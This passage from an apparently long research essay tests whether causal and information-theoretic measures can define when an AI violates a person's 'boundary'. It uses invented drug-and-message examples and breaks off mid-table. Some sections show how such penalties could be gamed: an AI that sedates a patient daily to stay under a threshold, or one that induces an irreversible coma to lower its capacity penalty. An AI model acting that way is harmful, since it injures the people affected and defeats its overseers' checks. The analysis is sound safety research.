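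Kenton and colleagues want to identify agents by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can push the mouse to the left once, which changes its position but no mechanism. Or she can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many rounds. The mouse then changes its decision rule, which marks it as an agent. By contrast, a rock that happens to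 fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a designed plug, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

The experimenter finds the arrows by holding everything else fixed and switching one variable between settings, as one would to test for the bypass. She doesn't need to know how often each setting normally occurs. This procedure would expose the AI that always gives the drug, because she can intervene to see what happens without the drug.

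But the procedure shows only whether an arrow exists, and infiltration was supposed to be an amount. The amount matters because, as Lakin concedes, every human blanket leaks to some extent. To measure it, Dalcy would let the mechanisms generate $\phi$ and then count bits as before. This works well for guns and food but not for the AI, because the mechanism behind $D$ is the AI's own policy. If the policy is to give the drug every day, the distribution derived from the mechanisms contains only drugged days, and infiltration is zero again.

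It is also doubtful that an AI's policy is a stable mechanism in the sense that Dalcy needs. Much work on causation assumes that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in high countries as in low ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that decision rules violate this assumption, because an agent adapts its rule when other mechanisms change. If its designers start to penalize infiltration, an AI might well change how often it gives the drug, which would change the distribution they use to measure infiltration.

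A causal influence diagram specifies a mechanism for each fact about the world but not for the decision, since the agent can choose any distribution over its actions. So the model contains everything that $\phi$ requires except the probability of each action the AI could take.

Mechanisms also depend on the modeller. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is relative to the chosen variables. If the modeller leaves out what an agent wants, the method labels the causes of it as the agent's goals instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same model of the mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included.

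### Information flow under intervention

When another reader asked whether mutual information and causation were linked, Dalcy replied that a quick literature search had turned up nothing interesting. There is a small literature on the question, going back at least to *Information Flows in Causal Networks* by Ay and Polani (2006, journal version 2008). They compare measuring information flow to tracing the water in a river by adding a dye that isn't normally there and looking for it downstream. With information, one would add random noise and look for traces of it elsewhere in the system. They warn that the analogy is imperfect because information, unlike water, isn't additive.

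Their measure takes the formula for mutual information and replaces observed values with values that someone sets by intervention. For the drug it is

$$I(D \to V) = \sum_{d} \Pr(d) \sum_{v} \Pr(v \mid do(d))\, \log_2 \frac{\Pr(v \mid do(d))}{\sum_{d'} \Pr(d')\,\Pr(v \mid do(d'))}$$

The numerator in the logarithm is the probability that the person ends up in state $v$ if someone sets the AI's decision to $d$. The denominator, which serves as the reference, is the probability of the same state if the decision is instead drawn at random with its usual frequencies. A conditional version also fixes other variables, such as the message, by intervention. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that removing the interventions from the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

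The interventions do exclude correlation without influence, so the flow is zero for an AI that gives sugar pills only to agitated people. They also detect influence that observation misses. Ay and Polani describe two processes that start in opposite states, 0 and 1, with either order equally likely. At every step each copies the other, so both alternate between 0 and 1. An observer who knows the first process's present state can predict its next state perfectly, and knowing the second's state adds nothing. Transfer entropy, a standard measure of how much one process improves predictions of another, is therefore 0, although the first process gets its next state entirely from the second. Information flow is 1 bit. If each process instead inverts its own state and ignores the other, the observations are the same, but the flow is 0.

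Infiltration fails here in the same way as transfer entropy. Let the first process be a person's interior and the second her environment. The environment overwrites her interior at every step, but infiltration is zero because, once we know her interior's present state, knowing the environment's state doesn't help predict her interior's next one. Both starting orders are possible, so $\phi$ contains variation, and this failure is therefore separate from the one with the constant drug.

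*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) reports a similar result in a larger system, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. Under one rule, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and a few patterns travel across it. In the background, each cell's past almost completely predicts its future, so transfer entropy nearly vanishes. But information flow is about as high there as in the travelling patterns, because changing a neighbour would change the cell. Averaged over the whole automaton for influence one cell to the right, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after accounting for the other neighbour, and information flow was 0.523 bits.

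None of this helps with the AI that drugs the person every day. If $\Pr(D=1)=1$, the mixture in the denominator contains only the drugged outcome, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the flow is zero.

Ay and Polani say their quantity measures the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. They distinguish it from causal independence, which holds only if no setting of $D$, even one that never occurs, makes a difference to $V$. In their 2006 text, they claim that zero flow implies causal independence, provided that every setting of the variables held fixed has nonzero probability. The constant drug seems to be a counterexample, because nothing is held fixed and the flow is zero, yet withholding the drug would change the person's state completely. The claim also requires the AI to have a nonzero probability of taking each of its options.

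### Cutting the wire

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each arrow as a wire and ask how much would change if someone cut it. The receiving end still needs an input after the cut. They feed it random values that occur as often as they did before, but independently of everything else. If $Z$ stands for the other direct causes of $V$, the strength of the arrow from the AI's decision is

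$$C_{D \to V} = \sum_{d,z,v} \Pr(d,z,v)\, \log_2 \frac{\Pr(v \mid d,z)}{\sum_{d'} \Pr(d')\,\Pr(v \mid d',z)}$$

The denominator again contains a mixture over the AI's decisions, so the reference is a world in which the person receives the drug just as often but at random times.

They illustrate this with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to have it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. With recorded data, one can simulate the cut by shuffling the column that shows who received a dose and working out who would then have been infected. In the drug example, the measure misses constant control because the AI's record is a column of ones, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

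Janzing and colleagues explain the use of the old frequencies by imagining an attacker who cuts the wire and wants to hide the cut. She can see only what has been coming down the wire, so she sends signals with the same frequencies. This is a sensible convention for a general theory of causal strength, and they don't claim that it suits every purpose. It seems a poor one for judging an AI, because we aren't asking whether a substitute for its conduct would go unnoticed.

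Cutting handles one important case better than the alternatives. Suppose the AI watches the person and sedates her exactly when she becomes agitated, which happens on half of all days, and the drug again determines her state. If her present state still shows whether she was agitated when the AI decided, infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows her state also knows what the AI did. Information flow is also zero if we hold her agitation fixed by intervention, since that fixes the AI's decision too. Janzing and colleagues raise this kind of objection to information flow. Their own measure gives 1 bit, because it replaces the AI's decision with a coin toss that ignores her agitation. That is surely the better answer, since an AI that sedates someone whenever she gets upset has a lot of control over her. But information flow is also 1 bit if we hold nothing fixed. The results differ because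 of the reference, which is either what the AI does when she is in a particular state or what it does overall.

Redundant causes are harder to handle. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with an error-correcting code, which we can adapt to a hospital. Three AIs receive the same order each day, and on half of all days it is to sedate the patient. She falls asleep if at least two of them release the drug. If we cut the wire from any one AI, the other two still settle the outcome, so each AI's influence is 0 bits. Cutting all three wires together gives 1 bit. Each AI is in the position of the one that sedated a patient just before the careless nurse would have. Boundaries seemed to catch that AI when a baseline didn't, but here the measure of influence misses it too.

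The strength of an arrow also doesn't show where the influence began. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that such measures don't distinguish between information that a variable generates and information that it inherits from its own causes. An AI that administers whatever a doctor prescribes could have the same score as one that decides for itself what to administer.

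*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) argues that intervening disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the flow when nobody intervenes. It proposes a measure that needs no intervention. However, the undisturbed flow may be the wrong quantity for identifying a violation. If an AI drugs someone every day, for example, the drugging is hard to detect because nothing disturbs the AI's routine.

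For a single arrow with no other causes, Janzing and colleagues require the strength to equal ordinary mutual information. The scores for the drug that fixes $V$ therefore stay at 1, 0.469 and 0 bits. Janzing and colleagues also considered channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce, but preferred to measure influence as it actually occurs.

### Judging a single injection

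Every number so far is an average over the actions the AI might take, but someone who asks whether an AI has violated a boundary usually has a particular act in mind. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) argues that causal strength does not show how influence differs between courses of events. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes influence separately for each state of the world, but still averages over the agent's actions in that state.

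Lizier and Prokopenko break information flow down into single events by taking only the logarithm in Ay and Polani's formula, for one decision and one outcome. To judge an act before its outcome is known, one can average this logarithm over the outcomes that the act might have. Let $r$ be the reference distribution, which gives a probability to each thing the AI might have done. The influence of decision $d$ is then

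$$F_r(d) = \sum_{v} \Pr(v \mid do(d))\, \log_2 \frac{\Pr(v \mid do(d))}{\sum_{d'} r(d')\,\Pr(v \mid do(d'))}$$

$F_r$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution the act produces from the distribution the reference mixture produces. If $r$ is how often the AI actually makes each decision, averaging $F_r$ over decisions with those frequencies gives Ay and Polani's information flow.

For a second invented example, make the drug less reliable. The person is sedated ($V=1$) with probability 0.9 if the AI gives the drug and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the reference AI gives the drug with probability $q$, she is sedated in the reference mixture with probability $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$. When $q$ is one half this is 0.5, and the influence of giving the drug is

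$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

Other references give very different results for the same injection:

| How often the reference AI gives the drug | Chance of sedation in the reference | Influence of giving the drug | Influence of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0 bits | 2.536 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.036 bits | 1.786 bits |
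| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Never | 0.10 | 2.536 bits | 0 bits |

The drug, the person and the causal diagram are the same in every row. Suppose the designers allow for ordinary leaks by counting an act as a violation only if its influence exceeds 0.5 bits. The injection is then a violation by a wide margin if the reference AI never gives the drug, barely a violation if it gives the drug half the time, and permissible if it gives the drug nine times in ten. The verdict changes when $q$ passes about 0.52.

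The last column shows a worse problem. If the reference is to sedate the person nine times in ten, the AI violates her boundary by leaving her alone. If the reference is to sedate her half the time, the AI violates her boundary whether it sedates her or not. The formula measures only how far an act departs from the reference, so nothing in it makes sedation the intrusion and no sedation the normal state.

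The designers get the verdicts one would expect in both columns if the reference AI gives the drug less than about 48% of the time. But only a reference that never gives the drug scores leaving her alone at exactly zero, and that reference is a familiar one. Put all the probability on $D = 0$, so that $r(0) = 1$. The mixture in the denominator then has a single term, and the formula becomes

$$F_r(d) = \sum_{v} \Pr(v \mid do(d))\, \log_2 \frac{\Pr(v \mid do(d))}{\Pr(v \mid do(D=0))}$$

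The denominator is now the probability of each state of the person if the AI does nothing, which is the inaction baseline. The divergence takes the place of the distance $d$ in an impact measure. The only remaining difference is that the formula covers the person's interior instead of the whole world.

The inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines are the same when the AI makes a single decision. When it makes several, $r$ must be a distribution over whole sequences of actions. Putting all the probability on the sequence in which the AI never acts gives the inaction baseline, while putting it on the AI's actual sequence with only the last action replaced by doing nothing gives the stepwise baseline. Both are special cases of the reference distribution, and both still require a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give.

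Janzing and colleagues nearly make this point. In discussing how to separate direct from indirect effects, they mention that one could feed the cut wire a fixed value instead of random ones. They also describe the usual method for separating these effects, which compares an "active" value with a "reference" value, and note that drug trials have a natural reference, not taking the drug. Their own measure is meant to avoid choosing a reference by treating all possible values alike. It doesn't single out one value, but it still weights the values by how often they occur, and the table shows how much the weights matter.

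*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies another way of comparing distributions, based on the change in entropy, or uncertainty, that an intervention causes. The comparison is with the world before the intervention. For a single injection, the change in entropy can be zero even when the drug has a large effect. If the AI has never given the drug before, the person might have a 10% chance of being sedated before the injection and a 90% chance after it. The uncertainty is 0.469 bits in both cases, so the change is zero.

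The divergence has a weakness in the opposite direction. With the fully reliable drug of the first example, an injection has an influence of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit if the reference AI gives the drug half the time and 3.32 bits if it does so one time in ten. If the reference AI never gives the drug, the influence is infinite, because a sedated patient has probability zero under the reference. A penalty proportional to the influence would then forbid the injection however much good it did. It would also forbid a mild sedative as absolutely as a lethal one, provided each had an effect that never occurs without the drug. A different distance would fix this, but the measure would still depend on the reference.

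The worst option for safety is to take $r$ from the AI's own record, using the observed frequencies of its actions so that nobody has to choose. An AI that has drugged the person nine days in ten then has an influence of only 0.036 bits on each of those days, well under the limit. It exceeds the limit on the tenth day, when it leaves her alone, and it can get back under the limit by drugging her that day too. To prevent this, the designers have to fix $r$ without reference to what the AI actually does, and a causal diagram with no probabilities for the AI's decision doesn't contain a value they could use.

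## Can a rule over all alternatives replace a chosen one?

A causal diagram doesn't single out any value of the AI's decision, but a definition could use all the values at once. Averaging over them requires a frequency for each, while other rules don't need frequencies. A definition could require that no alternative make any difference to the person, check whether some alternative would have made a difference, or measure the largest difference the AI could make. Such rules already exist in computer security, the theory of causation and research on artificial agents, and each can be tried on the drug model.

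### No alternative makes a difference

The drug model has no arrow from $D$ to $V$, and so no bypass, if

$$f_V(p, d, \varepsilon_V) = f_V(p, d', \varepsilon_V) \quad \text{for all } p, d, d', \varepsilon_V$$

The formula mentions neither an idle AI nor any frequencies.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a rule of this kind to computer security. They wanted to state in general terms that one group of users has no effect on what another group sees. In a military system, for example, nothing that a user with top-secret clearance does should show up on the screen of a user with no clearance. They call this noninterference, a term unrelated to the interference of an agent that snatches sushi from a belt. Their system is a machine that receives a sequence $w$ of commands from its users. Write $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ for what user $u$ sees afterwards,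 and $\mathrm{del}_G(w)$ for the same sequence with every command from group $G$ deleted. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(\mathrm{del}_G(w)) \quad \text{for every } w$$

In the drug example, $G$ contains only the AI, and the person's interior takes the place of $u$. Her state must then be the same as if the AI had issued no commands. This is the inaction baseline again, except that it requires exact equality instead of measuring a distance. Rushby (1992) makes the comparison explicit in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, where information flows from one part of a system to another if the first part's actions change what the second perceives, compared with what it perceives "when those actions are not present".

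Later work often uses a different form. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) gives both, and the second compares every pair of sequences that differ only in the restricted group's commands:

$$\mathrm{del}_G(w) = \mathrm{del}_G(w') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(w')$$

Whatever the AI did, the person must end up in the same state, and neither sequence counts as the normal one. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) lists the two forms as equivalent. If the deletion form holds and $w$ and $w'$ are the same after deletion, then

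$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(\mathrm{del}_G(w)) = \mathrm{out}_u(\mathrm{del}_G(w')) = \mathrm{out}_u(w')$$

In the other direction, we take $\mathrm{del}_G(w)$ as the second sequence of the pair. So we can drop the baseline because, if every alternative has the same outcome, it doesn't matter which one we compare with. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) uses the same property of equality to compare each run only with runs that have one fewer secret action. Repeating that step eventually reaches a run with no secret actions. For impact measures, removing one action and removing all of them gave very different baselines, but under exact noninterference the two agree.

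Every human boundary lets some influence through, so a usable rule needs some tolerance, and the deletion and pairwise forms can then give different results. Suppose a person is asleep with probability 0.5 if the AI does nothing, 0.4 if it gives her a stimulant and 0.6 if it gives her a mild sedative, and that the designers accept differences of up to 0.15. Each drug changes the probability by 0.1 from the idle case, so the AI passes the deletion test. It fails the pairwise test because the probabilities under the two drugs differ by 0.2. The pairwise form also works where nobody can say what doing nothing means. For a car on a winding road, it would compare every pair of steering movements.

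A rule over all alternatives still needs a list of them. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) treats a system as a set of runs and requires any two runs whose inputs look the same to an observer to look the same to her throughout. If the set contains only what the AI does, an AI that gives the drug every day passes, because there is no run without the drug to compare. The deletion form can instead fail a harmless AI. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) states it as requiring every run to have a counterpart in the set with no restricted inputs and the same visible outputs. An AI that hands out a harmless sugar pill every day fails, because the set has no run without a pill. Goguen and Meseguer avoid both results by letting $w$ be any sequence of commands. The list should therefore cover what the AI could do, even if it never does it.

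Chance causes a further difficulty because the 1982 definition covers only deterministic systems, as *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (2016) notes. A later rule for other systems, nondeducibility, requires that whatever an observer sees be compatible with anything the restricted user might have done. A drug that sedates nine times out of ten passes this test. The person may be asleep or awake whether or not she was given the drug, so her state is always compatible with either decision. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, regards nondeducibility as a theory of information sharing rather than of information flow, and finds the proper treatment of causal factors "very tricky". For the drug, the obvious remedy is to compare the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, instead of the possibilities.

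### Judging a system and judging an act

Even with that remedy, noninterference can't determine whether a particular injection was a violation. *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains that it isn't a property of single runs, since refuting it takes at least two. A complete record of the day the AI drugged the person can't show a violation by itself. Only comparing it with a record of a day the AI left her alone shows that her state depends on the AI. That dependence exists on both days, so the ward fails the test as long as the AI controls the syringe, whether or not it injects anyone. The designers can pass the test by taking the syringe away. Noninterference is therefore a sensible requirement for how to build the ward, but judging whether the AI wronged a patient on a given day takes another rule.

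Plain noninterference also forbids talking to the person. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) gives the example of a user who publishes her grandmother's maiden name on her blog. Noninterference fails as soon as another user can detect any of her activity, even if the activity is harmless and the information is useless. In the drug model, a message that changes the person's mind breaks the rule just as the drug does.

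Goguen and Meseguer therefore allow exceptions. Two groups may communicate only through a channel $A$, a set of permitted commands, if none of their other commands lets one group interfere with the other. If sending a message is in $A$ and giving the drug isn't, the rule permits the message and forbids the drug. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of a message has to go through the encryption unit, while its address goes unencrypted through a second component, the Bypass, so that the network can deliver the message. Nothing may get from the incoming side to the outgoing side by any other route. Rushby reports that the original method of stating such rules was wrong, and that a correct one has to take into account everything that happens after an action. The incoming side may influence the outgoing side only if the encryption unit or the Bypass acts in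 between. For a person, the senses would have to act in between.

Exceptions can also depend on what has happened so far, so they can account for consent. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a user tries a command, then receives the right to use it, then tries again. The first attempt must have no visible effect, but the second may. If a patient's consent takes the place of that right, the rule distinguishes a sedative given before she agrees from one given afterwards.

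Anyone who lists the exceptions supplies a baseline in the form of a rule. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge this, and want a designer to find out what a community needs before formalizing anything, because security needs differ between organizations.

### Some alternative would have made a difference

The theory of actual causation is about particular events, such as whether this dose put this patient to sleep. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build on a definition that Joseph Halpern published with Judea Pearl in 2005. Slightly simplified, the event $X = x$ caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

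1. Both the event and the outcome actually happened.
2. There is some other value $x'$, and some setting $w$ of variables off the causal path, such that the outcome fails under $do(X = x', W = w)$. With $X = x$ the outcome must still occur, whether one puts all or only some of those variables at $w$, and even if variables on the path return to their actual values.
3. The cause contains no superfluous parts.

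$W$ handles cases with backups. Take the careless nurse who would have given the sedative if the AI hadn't. Let $R = 1$ if she is ready to give it, let $N = (1-D)\times R$ be her dose, and let $V = \max(D, N)$, so that either dose puts the patient to sleep. If we remove the AI's dose, the patient still sleeps, because the nurse gives the sedative instead. But if we also hold $N$ at its actual value of 0, then $D = 0$ leaves the patient awake, so the AI's dose caused the patient's sleep. Halpern and Hitchcock reach the same verdict on an assassin with a backup. The definition also handles the three AIs of which any two are enough to sedate a patient, where cutting a single wire gave all three an influence of zero. If we suppose that one of them had held back, each of the others becomes decisive, so each is a cause.

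These results are good, and they don't require choosing a normal action, because $x'$ can be any alternative. But allowing any alternative also makes the definition fail as a test for violations. Suppose the drug always works, so $V = D$, and the AI leaves the person alone. Then $D = 0$ and $V = 0$. Setting $D$ to 1 would have sedated her, so the AI's decision caused her to be awake. If a violation is any act that causes the state of someone's interior through the bypass, then the AI violates her boundary by not drugging her, and so does a porter who could have used the same syringe but walked past it.

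Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this problem with the example of a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. A neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Under the definition, the heat and the neighbour are both causes, and so is every other neighbour who could have watered the flowers, whether or not anyone had asked them to. Some philosophers deny that an omission can ever be a cause, others accept that it can, and one view is that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

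They trace the trouble to cases that have the same equations but call for different verdicts. A forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, and when both happen, it seems reasonable to call both causes. Suppose instead that an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is the same equation with different variables. But most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. No definition that uses only the equations can give both answers.

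Their solution is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A comparison world then counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one:

$$s_{X=x',\,W=w} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

Halpern (2008) had earlier repaired the definition in a similar way in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. He had found that no fixed list of far-fetched possibilities would work, because how far-fetched a possibility is has to depend on what actually happened.

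The repair works for the drug if worlds without it are more normal than worlds with it. When the AI sedates the person, she is awake and undrugged in the comparison world. That world is more normal than the actual one, so it counts, and the AI caused her sedation. When the AI leaves her alone, the comparison world contains the drug, which makes it less normal, so it doesn't count. The definition now separates the two cases, but it relies on someone having ranked the worlds by how normal they are.

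Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave the ranking open. The candidates they mention include a system's state at some starting time and how it develops if nothing disturbs it. These closely resemble the starting-state and inaction baselines of impact measures. A third candidate is statistical frequency, under which an AI that drugs someone every day makes drugging normal and so stops counting as a cause of her condition. One could also treat absences as always more normal than events, but Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that people can reliably distinguish the two. For example, an action hero who survives a gas attack by holding her breath can be described as doing something or as failing to breathe.

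Laws, moral rules and policies can also supply the ranking, and experiments suggest that people use them. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one, which only the assistants are allowed to do. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did, although either could have prevented it by leaving a pen. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we must be able to apply the rule before we know who caused what, as we can with a rule against taking pens but not with "don't cause problems". By the same reasoning, a ranking meant to identify boundary violations can't rest on a norm against violating boundaries.

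They don't think this makes causation arbitrary. Once someone has chosen suitable variables, the equations are objective, and people can argue for and against a ranking, as lawyers do in court. That seems right, and it means a definition of violation can be reasonable even if it depends on a reference.

In a footnote, they add that a more detailed model can sometimes make normality unnecessary. If the coffee model includes a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause, even without a normality ranking. Adding a variable doesn't help in the drug example. If the concentration of the drug in the blood were added between $D$ and $V$, withholding the drug would keep the concentration at zero and so still cause the person to be awake.

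### The largest difference the AI could make

Channel capacity, the most mutual information that any inputs could produce, is the basis for a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions, set by intervention, to what it later senses. To measure an AI's power over a person, one can put her interior at the receiving end:

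$$C(D \to V) = \max_{r} \sum_d r(d)\, F_r(d)$$

With the less reliable drug (probabilities 0.9 and 0.1), 0.469 bits of uncertainty about her state remain once the AI's decision is known, whichever decision it makes. The total uncertainty about her state is at most 1 bit, reached when the AI gives the drug half the time. So the capacity is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, which is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel with a 10% error rate.

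Calculating capacity doesn't require an estimate of how often the AI gives the drug, so an AI that gives it every day is still detected. With the drug that always works, its information flow was 0 bits, but its capacity is 1 bit. Capacity also detects a rare option among many harmless ones. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit. An AI with 99 ways of saying good morning and one way of sedating the patient would get the same two scores.

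The maximization still involves a reference distribution, however, because it produces one. Salge and colleagues describe the standard algorithm for computing capacity, which calculates $F_r$ for every action, gives more weight to the actions with more influence, and repeats. In the drug example, the algorithm converges on giving the drug half the time. Under that reference, injecting the person and leaving her alone scored the same.

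Capacity measures the power an AI holds, whether or not the AI uses it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes capacity as what an agent may, but need not, change. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the power of humans, also uses the maximizing policy only to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do. An AI that controls the syringe scores 0.531 bits whether it has never touched the syringe or gives an injection every morning. Someone deciding whether to give an AI the syringe might well want this number. But a penalty based on it is the same whether or not the AI gives the injection today, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to refrain.

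Over a longer period, the penalty can give the AI a reason to harm the person. Suppose the designers penalize the AI each day for its capacity to change her state over the next day. If it leaves her alone for 30 days with the syringe at hand, its penalties total about 15.9 bits. If it puts her into an irreversible coma on the first day, nothing it does afterwards can change her state, so its total penalty is only the first day's 0.531 bits. Handing over the syringe that day would reduce the total nearly as much, but the penalty gives the AI no reason to prefer doing so.

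Capacity also depends on what the AI knows. Suppose one pill sedates a person and another keeps her awake, but which does which depends on her genes. Both genetic types are equally common. If the AI doesn't know her type, either pill sedates her with probability one half, so the capacity is 0. If it knows her type, the capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent can have no empowerment overall and still have some once it can distinguish the states of the world. Yet even when the AI chooses blindly, swapping the pills would change any particular person's state, and the missing-arrow rule detects this dependence while capacity does not.

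### Swapping the names

None of these rules says that giving the drug is a violation and withholding it isn't. A short argument, invented for the purpose, shows that this is no accident. Take the drug that always works, so $V = D$, and rename the values. Call giving the drug 0 and withholding it 1, and call sleep 0 and wakefulness 1:

$$D' = 1 - D, \qquad V' = 1 - V$$

Since $V = D$, we also have $V' = D'$, so the diagram and the equation are unchanged. The day on which the AI drugged the person was $D = 1, V = 1$ and is now $D' = 0, V' = 0$, the values that used to describe the day on which it left her alone. A rule that uses only the diagram, the equation and the actual values therefore has the same input for both days, so it must count both acts as violations or neither.

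The argument's three premises are that the rule uses only the diagram, the mechanisms and the values that actually occurred, that renaming the values doesn't change the verdict, and that some renaming turns one act into the other without changing any mechanism.

Rejecting the first premise means adding something to the model, such as frequencies or a ranking of worlds by normality, and these are references. Rejecting the second means treating the label 0 as meaning that nothing happened, which makes the label a baseline. Measuring the dose in milligrams doesn't avoid this. Zero is the only dose that adds nothing to another dose, but someone still has to decide that it is the innocent choice, and for an AI that runs a diabetic's insulin pump it clearly isn't.

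The third premise depends on the model. It holds for the drug with error rates of 10% each way, because swapping the names swaps two equal rates. It fails if the person falls asleep 90% of the time with the drug and 5% of the time without it. A rule could then distinguish the acts, for example by counting whichever act leaves her state less certain as the intrusion. With these numbers, that is giving the drug, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, against 0.286 for withholding it. But if a better drug worked 99% of the time, giving it would leave only 0.081 bits, and the rule would count withholding it as the intrusion. So an asymmetry in the model isn't enough unless it is related to why drugging people is wrong.

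Halpern and Hitchcock's argument about the forest fire and the antidote is the closest published argument to this one. They compare two different stories that share an equation, and a critic can reply that a better model of either story would distinguish them. This argument compares two acts in one story. Adding the drug's concentration in the blood to the model doesn't distinguish the acts, because one can swap the names of high and low concentrations too.

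The argument fails when the two acts leave different mechanisms behind. Suppose that the day after an injection, the person's state is the same whatever message she reads, but if there was no injection, her state matches the message. Renaming values cannot turn a constant mechanism into one that copies the message, so a rule could distinguish the two acts by structure alone.

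## Can a causal diagram separate permitted from forbidden influence?

Under the boundary proposals, an AI may change a person's mind by talking to her but not by drugging her. If a single act does both, an arrow from the AI's decision to her interior shows that a forbidden path exists, but not whether that path affected the outcome. Judging the act requires knowing how much of the change in her came through the drug and how much through the message.

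Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along a path as, roughly, how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled along that path alone. The usual example is a birth-control pill that raises the risk of blood clots through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled, women on the pill would have as many clots as other women, even though the pill affected their risk along both paths. Similarly, if an AI sedated someone while sending her a message alarming enough to keep her awake, it would have drugged her even though she was no sleepier than before.

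### Four kinds of effect

Pearl set out the standard formulas in 2001, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. For the drug model, let $V_d$ be the person's state if someone sets the AI's decision to $d$, let $V_{d,p}$ be her state if someone also sets the message to $p$, and let $P_d$ be the message she would receive under $d$. The formulas compare $d$ with a second decision, $d^*$:

$$\begin{aligned}
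\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[V_d] - \mathbb{E}[V_{d^*}] \\
\text{controlled direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[V_{d,p}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{d^*,p}] \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[V_{d,P_{d^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{d^*}] \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[V_{d^*,P_d}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{d^*}]
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect includes influence by every route. The controlled direct effect fixes the message at $p$ in both worlds, so only the drug can make a difference. The natural direct effect also isolates the drug, but it fixes the message at the one she would have received under $d^*$. The natural indirect effect isolates the message: she receives the message that goes with $d$ but the treatment that goes with $d^*$.

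All four formulas contain $d^*$, which Pearl calls the reference value. The controlled effect also requires choosing a value for the message. The natural effects don't, because the message is computed from the model, but the natural direct effect uses the message that would occur under $d^*$ and so depends on the reference value twice.

Pearl recommends the controlled and natural direct effects for different purposes. In his example, a treatment gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the treatment works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs the controlled effect. A manufacturer that plans to eliminate the headache, and wants to know whether the drug will still work on patients who then take less aspirin, needs the natural effect. Pearl also describes the natural effect as the one to use for attribution, which here means deciding whether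 a recovery was due to the treatment itself. Judging a violation also involves attribution, so the natural effects seem appropriate.

### A drug that works only with a message

An invented example shows how far the answer depends on the reference. A drug makes a person suggestible, and a message asks her to hand over her savings. Neither has any effect alone, but if she receives both, she agrees. The AI's only choice is whether to send both or neither. So $P = D$, and $V = 1$ exactly when $D = 1$ and $P = 1$. The AI acts, and she agrees. Taking inaction as the reference gives the following:

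| Effect of acting | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
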